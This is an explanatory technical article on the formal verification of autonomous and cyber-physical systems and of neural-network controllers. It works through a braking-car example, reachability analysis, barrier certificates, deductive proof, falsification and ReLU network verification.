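# Formal verification of autonomous and cyber-physical systems, and the verification of their neural networks

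## What is being verified, and what a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, with a computer checking the steps, to establish that a system meets a precise written statement of what it must do. Early work verified computer chips and software. In cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft and power grids, software senses and acts on physical processes. These systems are harder to verify because a proof has to cover the physics as well as the code. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) names two building blocks for all work of this kind: models, which describe a system's behaviour, and specifications, which state its requirements.

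Some cyber-physical systems are also autonomous. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, define an autonomous robotic system as a machine that uses artificial intelligence, has a physical presence and interacts with the real world. Many such machines now contain neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose numerical settings come from training on data. Researchers in a younger field try to prove properties of the networks themselves, and their work has merged with the verification of cyber-physical systems. Doubts remain about whether the combined methods scale to real machines and whether what they prove is worth knowing.

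### A car that must stop

As an example, a car is driving on a straight road with a stationary obstacle ahead. Its software has three parts. Perception turns camera and radar readings into estimates, for instance that the obstacle is 50 metres away and the car is moving at 20 metres per second. Planning chooses a response, such as stopping or steering round the obstacle. Control turns the plan into commands to the motor and brakes many times a second.

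Engineers call the physical thing under control the plant. Here it is the car's body, tyres and brakes, and equations of motion describe it. The controller is the software, or the neural network, that chooses the plant's inputs. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. In this case, the car must never reach the obstacle. This is a safety property, meaning a specification that no unsafe state ever occurs. A car that stays parked satisfies it, so people usually want a car to satisfy other properties too.

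The car moves smoothly while its software switches abruptly, and a model has to hold both. The usual device is the hybrid automaton, which combines discrete modes with differential equations governing each mode. Write x for the car's position, v for its speed and m for the position of the obstacle. Two modes are enough:

- In "drive", x″ = A: the car gains speed at a constant rate A.
- In "brake", x″ = −B: the car loses speed at a constant rate B until it stands still.

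The automaton also needs a set of allowed starting positions and speeds, a condition for remaining in each mode (in "brake" the speed may not go below zero, since brakes do not push a car backwards) and a rule for jumping between modes. A sensible rule is to switch to "brake" when the remaining distance, m − x, falls below a threshold that depends on the speed. The required threshold is determined by the car's stopping distance and can be proved.

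### Reachable sets, sound answers and complete ones

The reachable set contains all the states the system can enter from the allowed starting states and inputs. If it contains no unsafe state, the safety property holds. The car's state is its position and speed. If the car starts between 0 and 1 metre along the road, at 9 to 10 metres per second, and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, then one second later its position is between 10 and 12 metres and its speed is between 11 and 12 metres per second. Not every combination of these positions and speeds can occur. For example, the car can be at 12 metres only if it started at 1 metre and 10 metres per second, so its speed must now be 12 metres per second. On a graph of position against speed, the reachable states fill a slanted parallelogram.

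The rectangle drawn around that parallelogram is an over-approximation, which is a simpler set that contains the true set. Rectangles take little computation, and with more complicated equations the true shape may be impossible to write down. If the rectangle contains no unsafe state, neither does the parallelogram inside it. However, the check can raise false alarms. If rounding outward extends the rectangle to 15 metres and the obstacle is at 14 metres, the check fails, even though no run of the model gets past 12 metres in that second.

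A verifier is sound if everything it declares proven is true of the model. Over-approximation preserves soundness because a set containing every reachable state includes any reachable collision. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. The 15-metre rectangle shows that a sound tool can be incomplete, since the property is true but the tool cannot confirm it. When a property is false, the most useful output is a counterexample, a concrete input or run that violates the specification. For the car, that would be a starting position and speed from which it hits the obstacle, and an engineer can replay it.

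Reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, even with only three continuous variables, which means that no algorithm can answer every reachability question correctly. Tool builders therefore restrict the models (reachability is decidable for timed automata, in which every continuous variable is a clock running at the same rate), ask a human for help, or accept "unknown" as an answer.

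### When the controller is a neural network

A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum (Tran and Xiang, 2020, *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*). Verification researchers most often study the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

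A toy controller with a single ReLU unit could compute the braking command as max(0, 0.5v − 0.1d), where v is the speed in metres per second and d is the remaining distance in metres. At 20 metres per second and 50 metres from the obstacle, the command is 5 metres per second squared. At the same speed and 250 metres, the sum is negative, so the car does not brake. Real networks have thousands of these units or more. For any fixed pattern of which units are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear function, but the number of possible patterns can double with every unit, which is the main reason verifying networks is difficult.

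Open-loop verification proves a property of the network alone, from its inputs to its outputs. For example, one line of arithmetic proves that the toy controller commands braking of at least 5 metres per second squared whenever the speed is at least 20 metres per second and the distance is at most 50 metres. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would stop within 40 metres if it kept braking at that rate, so the property seems reassuring.

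The car still crashes, because the braking command shrinks as the car slows and the property does not apply below 20 metres per second. If the car starts at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from the obstacle, and the brakes deliver the command perfectly, the equations of motion show that it reaches the obstacle after about 4.7 seconds, still moving at nearly 4 metres per second. Closed-loop verification would catch this because it proves a property of the network and the plant interacting over time. Tran and Xiang make the same distinction, noting that specifications for a network usually constrain its outputs, while specifications for a system controlled by a network usually constrain the states of the plant.

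### Why test driving falls short

An obvious alternative to all this mathematics is to drive the car and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how much driving that would take. Let R be the probability of getting through one mile without a failure. The probability of getting through n miles without one is then Rⁿ, and n failure-free miles support the claim that the car is at least that reliable with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for the distance gives

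n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so R = 1 − 0.0000000109. By the formula, demonstrating this R with 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

That is the cheap case, since it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also computed the miles needed to pin down the rate of an imperfect car, and the miles needed to show that it beats human drivers by a fifth:

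| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

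The human benchmark has changed little since. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The formula gives 272 and 294 million miles for those rates.

Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the figure that once looked out of reach. That total does not pass the test, because the formula requires miles free of deaths and Waymo's published category combines deaths with serious injuries. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company does not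 yet have enough miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics. Waymo also advises against using a national average for comparison, because crash rates differ so much from place to place.

Driving data can measure the rates of more common events, as the right-hand columns of the table suggest. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found a rate of injury crashes 81% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. This is strong evidence about injuries in four cities, but it came after the cars were carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a developer could show before release. Waymo bases the release decision on a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence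 that the system is safe enough, and uses the crash statistics as a check afterwards.

This arithmetic is not an argument for proof in particular. Kalra and Paddock list mathematical modelling and analysis alongside simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies as supplements to test driving, and they expect uncertainty to remain with all of them. Luckcuck and colleagues go further, turning to formal methods because they claim that testing and simulation alone cannot provide sufficient evidence for certifying autonomous robots. A safety proof shows that an unsafe event never occurs provided that certain assumptions hold. It does not give a death rate, and people still have to measure how often those assumptions fail on real roads.

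### The distance between the model and the machine

Every proof shows that a model meets a written specification under certain assumptions. For the car, the assumptions include brakes that deliver at least B, correct measurements of position and speed, a stationary obstacle, and a controller that runs on time. If any of these is false on a real road, the car can crash even though the proof is correct.

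Automatic emergency braking, a close relative of the example, shows how this happens. American regulators issued a rule for it in 2024. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) describes tests that require intervention at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 for a pedestrian. The rule covers only vehicles under 10,000 pounds, which excludes heavy trucks, but some of these already have automatic braking problems. According to *NHTSA*, a trade-press article in Land Line, the regulator has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023 after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle in the road. In some instances the truck came to a complete stop in its lane.

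The model assumes that perception reports an obstacle only when one exists, which is not true of those trucks. The specification is also too weak, since a truck that halts on an empty road still satisfies "never reach the obstacle". A clause against needless braking would repair the specification, but proving it would require a model of the sensors' errors, which is much harder to write than x″ = −B.

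The plant has the same problem in a milder form. Lewie Pugh of the truckers' association OOIDA told a House committee in 2024 that stopping a tanker, with liquid moving inside it, is completely different from stopping a trailer of paper towels. The automaton represents these differences in braking with a single number, B. An engineer can keep the proof valid by choosing a B low enough for the worst load, but the truck will then brake earlier than it needs to when empty.

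A proof replaces doubt about countless possible runs with doubt about a list of assumptions, which engineers can test or monitor one at a time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the machine, and several kinds of evidence help in judging it. A mathematical proof shows that a property holds in every run of a model. Tool competitions, in which verifiers attempt the same problems under the same time limits, show what current tools can solve and how fast. A case report shows that a team got a method to work on one particular design, often with the method's inventors doing the work. Service records show whether machines stayed within their limits, but seldom whether the proof was the reason. Labour records show how much time people spend on a proof. Surveys show what engineers and researchers think they need. Regulators' requirements show what an authority will accept before it lets a machine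 operate.

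## Proving that a moving machine stays within safe limits

No algorithm can decide every reachability question about hybrid automata, so every practical method makes some compromise. The tools that have had the most success in industry search for faults but do not prove that a system is safe.

### What a computer can decide

Timed automata are the best-behaved models with continuous variables. *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) defines them as finite-state machines with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can reset a clock to zero and can require a clock's reading to lie in a certain range. This is enough to model a channel that delivers every message 3 to 5 time units after receiving it.

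Clocks take real values, so a timed automaton has infinitely many states, but most of the differences between them don't affect what the automaton can do. Suppose an automaton has two clocks and compares them only with whole numbers up to 5. The readings (1.2, 3.7) and (1.3, 3.9) then lead to the same possible behaviour, because each clock lies between the same two whole numbers and the second clock will reach its next whole number first in both cases. Alur and Dill group such readings into regions. There are finitely many regions, so a program can search them like any finite graph. The search problem is in PSPACE, which means it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, although the running time may be exponential.

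Clocks cannot describe a water tank that fills at an uncertain rate. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) therefore studied rectangular automata, in which each variable changes at any rate within a fixed interval. In their example, the water level falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises at 1 to 3, depending on a valve. They proved that reachability is decidable for these automata if variables with different rate intervals are never compared and each variable is given a new value whenever its rate interval changes. The proof translates an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks. Roughly, a pair of clocks tracks the lowest and highest value each variable could have.

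The result no longer holds if either condition is relaxed. Adding even one stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume, to a timed automaton makes reachability undecidable. Henzinger and colleagues prove this by encoding a two-counter machine, a primitive computer that can run any program. A method for deciding whether the automaton reaches a given state would then also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

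The car is on the wrong side of this boundary for two reasons. When it starts to brake, its acceleration changes from A to −B, but its speed continues from its previous value. Its position also changes at rate v, which is not limited to a fixed interval. We can still use some algebra to determine whether the car is safe.

Limiting the time period makes reachability decidable for only some hybrid automata. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that the time-bounded problem is decidable for rectangular automata whose rates are never negative, but undecidable once both positive and negative rates are allowed. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that reachability is undecidable even without switching, for nonlinear systems with only one mode.

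A more productive idea is to relax the question slightly. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, let the user pick a tolerance δ, as small as desired. Their algorithm takes a statement about real numbers, such as an encoding of "the car does not hit the obstacle within ten seconds", and returns one of two answers:

- The statement is true.
- A slightly stricter version of the statement is false. If the original requires d > 0, for example, the stricter version requires d > δ.

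The answer "true" fully proves a safety statement. The other answer means that some perturbation whose size is controlled by δ would make the system unsafe. If the car stops half a millimetre short of the obstacle and δ is one millimetre, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either. This matters little in practice, because nobody should rely on a margin of half a millimetre.

The result requires every variable to range over a bounded interval, but it allows sines, exponentials and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations. This is a large gain, because adding the sine function to ordinary real arithmetic makes the exact problem undecidable. With differential equations included, the relaxed problem is PSPACE-complete. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) extends the approach to hybrid automata, given limits on the number of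 jumps and the time. Decidability of this sort guarantees an answer eventually, but not within a practical time, and most verification of hybrid systems uses methods that aren't guaranteed to produce an answer.

### Reachability: moving a whole set forward

A simulation starts from one state and moves it forward in small time steps. Set propagation does the same with a whole set of states at once. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, describe the standard scheme for linear systems, in which the equations of motion are x′ = Mx + w. Here x is the list of state variables, M is a fixed matrix, and w is a disturbance that can take any value in a bounded set W. With a time step τ, each new set comes from the previous one by the rule

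Sₖ = e^(Mτ) Sₖ₋₁ ⊕ τW ⊕ E.

The matrix e^(Mτ) moves each state to where it would be one step later without disturbance. The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. Adding τW approximates the effect of the disturbance during the step, and adding E, a small ball with a radius proportional to τ², covers the error in that approximation.

The starting set S₀ must contain every state that occurs *during* the first step, not only those at its two ends. To build it, the tool takes the smallest convex set containing both the initial states and their images one step later, then enlarges it by an error term. Together, the sets S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on contain every state the system can reach up to the chosen time. If none of them contains an unsafe state, the model is safe for that long. The excess shrinks in proportion to τ if the tool can apply the rule exactly, which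 depends on how it stores the sets.

**Boxes** store one interval per variable. They take little computation, but rotating or slanting a box produces a different shape, which the tool has to enclose in a new box at every step.

**Zonotopes** store a centre c and a list of vectors called generators:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1 }.

The tool applies a matrix to a zonotope by multiplying the centre and each generator by the matrix. It adds two zonotopes by adding their centres and joining their lists of generators. Both operations are exact and fast, whereas adding two general polytopes stored as lists of faces can take time exponential in the number of variables.

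The car starts between 0 and 1 metre along the road at 9 to 10 metres per second, so the centre is (0.5, 9.5) and the generators are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). One second of acceleration at 2 metres per second squared moves the centre to (11, 11.5). The first generator stays the same and the second becomes (0.5, 0.5), because a car that starts faster also gets further. The new centre and generators describe the slanted parallelogram exactly, whereas a box could only enclose it.

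#### The wrapping effect

Drawing a new box around the reachable states at every time step compounds the error. For example, the state of a frictionless pendulum making small swings circles the origin when position and speed are in suitable units. Suppose each time step is an eighth of a turn and the initial set is a square with sides of length 1. After one step the square has turned by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2. The next step turns that larger box, so the tool has to draw a still larger one around it.

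After eight steps the true set is back where it started, with sides of length 1, but the computed box has sides of length (√2)⁸ = 16. After another full turn they are 256. This growth, called the wrapping effect, gets worse with smaller time steps because the tool redraws the box more often. As the steps shrink, the growth per turn approaches a factor of e^(2π), or about 535. A zonotope avoids the effect here because the tool just rotates the two generators, which give the original square again after eight steps.

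Disturbances add new generators to the zonotope at every step, so the time and memory needed grow with the square of the number of steps unless the tool trims the list. Trimming replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger, simpler one, which brings back the wrapping effect. For linear systems with a constant matrix, Althoff and colleagues describe a method that avoids both problems. The tool propagates the initial set and the effect of a single step's disturbance separately, and adds the propagated disturbance to a running total that it never multiplies by the matrix. Time and memory then grow only in proportion to the number of steps, with no loss of accuracy.

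#### Curved sets and switching

Nonlinear equations can bend sets into curved shapes, which zonotopes cannot follow because their sides are flat. **Taylor models** can follow the curves because they consist of a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, a Taylor model of sin x is x − x³/6, with an error of at most 0.0003. Taylor models can give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic when quantities depend on each other. To bound sin x − x, interval arithmetic subtracts the range of x from the range of sin x as if the two were unrelated and gets about ±0.98. The Taylor model cancels the two copies of x and gets about ±0.021, close to the true range.

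In reachability analysis, the polynomial gives the state at a later time as a function of the initial state. To find a valid error interval, the tool picks a candidate and substitutes the polynomial with that interval into the integral form of the differential equation. If the resulting error interval lies inside the candidate, the polynomial and the candidate interval together provably enclose the solution. Otherwise the tool tries a wider interval.

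Switching between modes is harder for all of these representations. When a set of states reaches a switching condition, only some of those states may be able to jump to a new mode. The tool has to isolate that part of the set, but the intersection of a zonotope with another set is usually not a zonotope, so the tool over-approximates again. The result becomes the initial set for the new mode. Chen and Sankaranarayanan say that no known representation performs all the necessary operations efficiently.

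Their 2022 survey reports that set propagation could handle linear systems with more than a billion state variables, linear hybrid systems with hundreds, and nonlinear systems with tens. The billion-variable result relied on sparse equations, in which each variable affects few others, and on computing only the aspects of the reachable set that mattered for the property. For linear systems more generally, *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) reports that specialised methods can handle thousands of state variables.

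Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe an analysis of an automated insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, using a nonlinear model of the patient and Flow\*, a tool based on Taylor models. The analysis proved that blood glucose stays below 260 milligrams per decilitre for 24 hours under one setting of the control algorithm, but could not establish the bound under another. The second setting may be dangerous, or the computed sets may have been too loose, and set propagation doesn't supply a concrete unsafe run to tell the two apart. The user can try different step sizes and polynomial degrees, which Chen and Sankaranarayanan say produce vastly different results in their own tool.

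### Barrier certificates: one function instead of many sets

Computing where the car goes at every moment is wasteful if the only question is whether it hits the obstacle. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie proposed looking instead for a function h of the state that satisfies three conditions:

1. h ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. h > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. h never increases as the system moves, so its rate of change along the equations of motion is at most zero.

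A barrier certificate is a function h of the system's state that is positive at every unsafe state, is at or below zero at every starting state, and never rises as the system runs. h therefore stays at or below zero, so no run reaches an unsafe state. In a hybrid automaton, jumps between modes must also keep h at or below zero.

For the braking car, write d for the remaining distance, v for the speed and b for the braking rate (the B of the "brake" mode). The equations of motion are d′ = −v and v′ = −b. Consider the quantity 2bd − v². Its rate of change is

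2b·(−v) − 2v·(−b) = −2bv + 2bv = 0,

so it stays constant for as long as the car brakes. Now let h = v² − 2bd. Condition 3 holds because h is constant. Condition 1 holds if the car starts at least v²/(2b) from the obstacle. The unsafe states are those where the car has reached the obstacle and is still moving, so d ≤ 0 and v > 0. There h is at least v², which is positive, so condition 2 holds too.

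At 20 metres per second, with b = 5 metres per second squared and 50 metres to go, 2bd − v² is 500 − 400 = 100. It is still 100 when the car stops, with 10 metres to spare. If the car starts braking from 39 metres away at the same speed, the quantity is −10, and the car hits the obstacle at √10, or about 3.2, metres per second. The argument works without time steps, a time limit or a solution to the differential equation.

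Finding h is the difficult part. For the car, it comes from physics, since v²/2 is the kinetic energy per kilogram and bd is the energy per kilogram that the brakes can remove over the remaining distance. For less familiar systems, a common approach is to choose a polynomial with unknown coefficients and use an optimiser to search for values that satisfy the conditions. The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of variables, from 15 for a degree-four polynomial in two variables to 1,001 in ten and 316,251 in fifty. Researchers have also trained neural networks to serve as h, but the network must then be verified too.

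A failed search shows only that the optimiser found no suitable function of the chosen form. Althoff and colleagues say success depends on how far the reachable states are from the unsafe ones and how complicated the reachable set's shape is. They add that a single function typically cannot describe that set accurately, and cite work that uses different functions for successive time intervals.

The car's certificate covers only braking. In "drive" mode the speed increases at rate A, and the rate of change of h is 2v(A + b), which is positive whenever the car is moving, so accelerating reduces the safety margin. The car is safe only if its controller switches to "brake" before h reaches zero, and real controllers take time to react.

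### Deductive proof, and the distance a car needs

Suppose the controller makes a decision at least once every ε seconds. If it decides to accelerate, the car may keep accelerating at A for the whole of that time. In the worst case:

- The car covers εv + Aε²/2 while accelerating.
- Its speed is then v + Aε.
- It needs a further (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop.

Expanding the square in the last expression gives v²/(2b) + Aεv/b + A²ε²/(2b). Adding the distance covered while accelerating and collecting terms gives the distance at which accelerating is still safe:

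d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With v = 20 metres per second, b = 5 and A = 2 metres per second squared, and ε = 0.1 seconds, the formula gives 42.8 metres. Without any delay it would give 40 metres. Most of the extra 2.8 metres is the distance the car covers before its next decision, and the rest is the extra braking distance from the speed it gains in that time. If the controller decides only once a second, the total rises to 69.4 metres.

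This is a pencil-and-paper argument, and a person can easily overlook a case in one. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic makes such arguments precise enough for a computer to check. It describes a hybrid system as a short program that mixes ordinary instructions with differential equations. A formula of the form [program] property means that the property holds after every possible run of the program. The car's program is a loop:

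`( (?safe; a := A  ∪  a := −b);  t := 0;  {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )*`

The test `?safe` passes only if the distance formula holds. The symbol ∪ stands for a choice between braking, which is always allowed, and accelerating, which is allowed only at a safe distance. The proof has to cover both options. The braces contain the equations of motion, followed by the conditions under which they apply, which are that the speed cannot go below zero and that the controller runs again within ε seconds. The star repeats everything any number of times.

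The central step is to find a loop invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. Here it is v² ≤ 2bd, which means that the car could still stop in time if it braked now. The proof has three parts:

1. **Braking preserves the invariant.** 2bd − v² stays constant, by the same calculation as for the barrier certificate.
2. **Accelerating preserves it too.** After t seconds the speed is v + At and the remaining distance is d − vt − At²/2. The invariant then requires d to be at least the value of the distance formula with t in place of ε. That value increases with t, and the test has already established the inequality for the longest possible time, ε.
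3. **The invariant implies safety.** If v² ≤ 2bd, then d cannot be negative, so the car never passes the obstacle. It may at worst touch it at zero speed.

The proof covers every positive braking rate and reaction time and every non-negative acceleration, so when a manufacturer fits weaker brakes, the theorem still holds and an engineer only has to put the new b into the formula. Set propagation would need either a new computation for the new brakes or a range for b fixed in advance. However, somebody has to find the invariant for the proof. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe methods for generating invariants automatically as quite limited in the systems they can handle, and say that these mostly play a supporting role inside a theorem prover such as KeYmaera, Platzer's tool for the logic, since succeeded by KeYmaera X.

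Proofs of this kind reduce to statements about polynomials, such as the inequality in part 2. Tarski proved that a computer can decide all such statements. However, Gao and colleagues note that the standard procedure has a doubly exponential lower bound, so its worst-case running time is at least exponential in an exponential. A proof with many variables may therefore get stuck on arithmetic that is solvable in principle, and the user then has to break it into smaller pieces or discard irrelevant assumptions. When a proof attempt fails, the user also has to work out whether the system is unsafe or the invariant was too weak.

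### Falsification: searching for a bad run

Falsification tools try to make the system fail rather than prove it safe. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) describe the usual setup in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*. The engineer writes the specification in signal temporal logic, which adds timed operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to statements about measured signals. Each run then receives a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. The size of the score indicates by how much.

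The score of "d > 0" at one moment is d. "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. For the specification "always d > 0", a run's score is therefore the smallest distance between the car and the obstacle during the run.

This turns the search for crashes into an optimisation problem. Suppose the car starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle, at 5 metres per second squared, and the optimiser can choose the initial speed. At 20 metres per second the score is 10 metres. At 22 it is 1.6, which suggests trying higher speeds, and at 23 it is −2.9 (if the simulation lets the car continue through the obstacle), so the optimiser has found a counterexample. Ordinary pass-or-fail testing would have passed the first two runs without indicating where to look next.

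The scores can mislead when a specification combines signals of very different sizes. If one part uses an engine speed in thousands of revolutions per minute and another uses a distance in metres, the score for "or" may keep coming from the engine speed, so the distance has no influence on the search. Kötz and colleagues mention ForeSee, a tool that addresses this problem by working through the parts of the formula separately.

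Each run also takes time, and physical experiments take much longer than simulations. Kötz and colleagues try to reduce the number of runs needed by learning a model of the system from the runs so far. They train a neural network to predict the system's rates of change, convert it into an explicit formula, and compute the input that would lead to the worst behaviour according to that formula. They then try this input on the actual system. The search ends if the system violates the specification; otherwise, they add the new run to the training data and repeat the process. They report that, in their own tests on benchmarks from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer runs than optimisers that don't model the system's dynamics.

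Falsification, which searches for a run that breaks the safety limits, cannot prove that a system is safe, however long the search continues. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small hybrid automaton with four modes from 5,000 random starting points, and only 6 runs entered one particular mode. In more realistic systems, they have seen nearly 100 million random simulations miss a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. An optimiser does better than random sampling, but it can also miss a violation by settling on a run that is only the least safe among similar runs. Even so, Chen and Sankaranarayanan say that falsification has been more successful in industry than the methods that prove safety.

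### Size, effort and strength of conclusion

| Method | Size of system | Human effort | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set propagation | Over a billion state variables for some linear systems, hundreds for linear hybrid ones, tens for nonlinear ones | Build the automaton and tune the tool | The model is safe up to a fixed time | The model may be unsafe, or the sets too loose |
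| Barrier certificate | Limited by the number of coefficients, which reaches 1,001 for degree four in ten variables | Choose a form for the function | The model is safe at all times | The model may be unsafe, or the form unsuitable |
| Deductive proof | Limited mainly by the arithmetic, whose cost rises steeply with the number of variables | Find invariants and guide the proof | The model is safe at all times, for every parameter value the proof allows | The model may be unsafe, or the invariant too weak |
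| Falsification | Any system that can run, though the search gets harder with more adjustable inputs | Write the specification and set up the runs | A concrete run violates the specification | Nothing follows |

For vehicles, the limit that matters most is tens of variables, because their equations are usually nonlinear. A single rigid aircraft with a simple controller fits within this limit, since it has twelve state variables (its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change). Five aircraft avoiding each other have sixty and may not fit. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe ways to split loosely connected systems into smaller parts, and consider these methods capable of treating hundreds of variables, but aircraft on a collision course are not loosely connected.

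The three kinds of proof are now applied to common problems. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on nonlinear dynamics lists six participating tools, including KeYmaera X, PRoTECT, which constructs barrier certificates, and set-based tools such as CORA and JuliaReach. PRoTECT was new to the category, since the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) names the other five. Reachability methods are most mature for linear systems, but only CORA and JuliaReach entered the linear category, according to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on linear dynamics. The organisers don't rank the tools in either category.

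Companies falsify more often than they prove, and the format of their models is probably a bigger reason for this than size. Control engineers mostly build their models in Simulink and Stateflow, graphical tools for designing and simulating controllers, while reachability tools generally expect a hybrid automaton. Chen and Sankaranarayanan say that translating Simulink and Stateflow models into hybrid automata is not simple. A falsification tool can run the Simulink model directly, but someone who wants a proof usually has to build a second model and show that it matches the original.

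## Proving properties of a neural network

A trained neural network is an exact mathematical function f, so proving properties of it doesn't require building a separate model. Verifiers read the network from a file, usually in ONNX, a standard exchange format. The user supplies an input set X and a condition P on the outputs, and the verifier must decide whether f(x) satisfies P for every x in X. In practice, it searches for a counterexample, and the property holds if none exists.

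The following network is small enough to verify by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂)

The inputs x₁ and x₂ can each take any value between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is f ≤ 2.5. The two ReLU units have inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and outputs a₁ and a₂.

### Why the problem is hard

The two units have four on-off patterns. The diagonals of the square of possible inputs divide it into four triangles, and each pattern applies in one of them. The function f is linear within each triangle, so its largest value there is easy to find.

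| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | f | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, so the property holds. However, 300 undecided units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. NP-completeness means that a fast algorithm for this problem would also give fast algorithms for many other problems that no one knows how to solve quickly in all cases.

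One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to v variables satisfies a list of c clauses, such as "p or q or not r". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that translates 3-SAT into networks with one hidden layer. Such a translation can work as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

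- For the clause above, the unit relu(r − p − q) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true.
- To rule out fractional inputs, the network computes relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) for each variable x. This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output y₂ is the sum of these terms.

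Some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly when the clauses have a solution. The network has c + 2v hidden units, the same number as in the benchmark. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Most practical questions are easier, because many units are always on or always off for inputs in X and need no case split.

### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Reluplex, the algorithm Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, delays splitting into cases for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, which solves linear constraints by giving every variable a value and then adjusting the values that break a bound. Reluplex treats the input z and output a of each unit as separate variables, and at first does not enforce a = relu(z).

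Reluplex looks for a counterexample to f ≤ 2.5 by adding the constraint a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.5. It might start with x₁ = x₂ = 0 and a₁ = a₂ = 1.25. These values satisfy the linear constraints, but z₁ is 0, so a₁ should be 0 too. Reluplex can repair this by raising z₁ to 1.25, for example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.25. Now z₂ is 0.75, but a₂ is still 1.25. Raising z₂ to 1.25 as well would require x₁ = 1.25, which is outside the allowed range. If Reluplex has to repair a unit repeatedly, it splits the unit into an "on" case and an "off" case. Here every case ends in a contradiction, so no counterexample exists.

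Another exact approach hands the problem to a general-purpose solver as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The encoding adds a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ uδ,  a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

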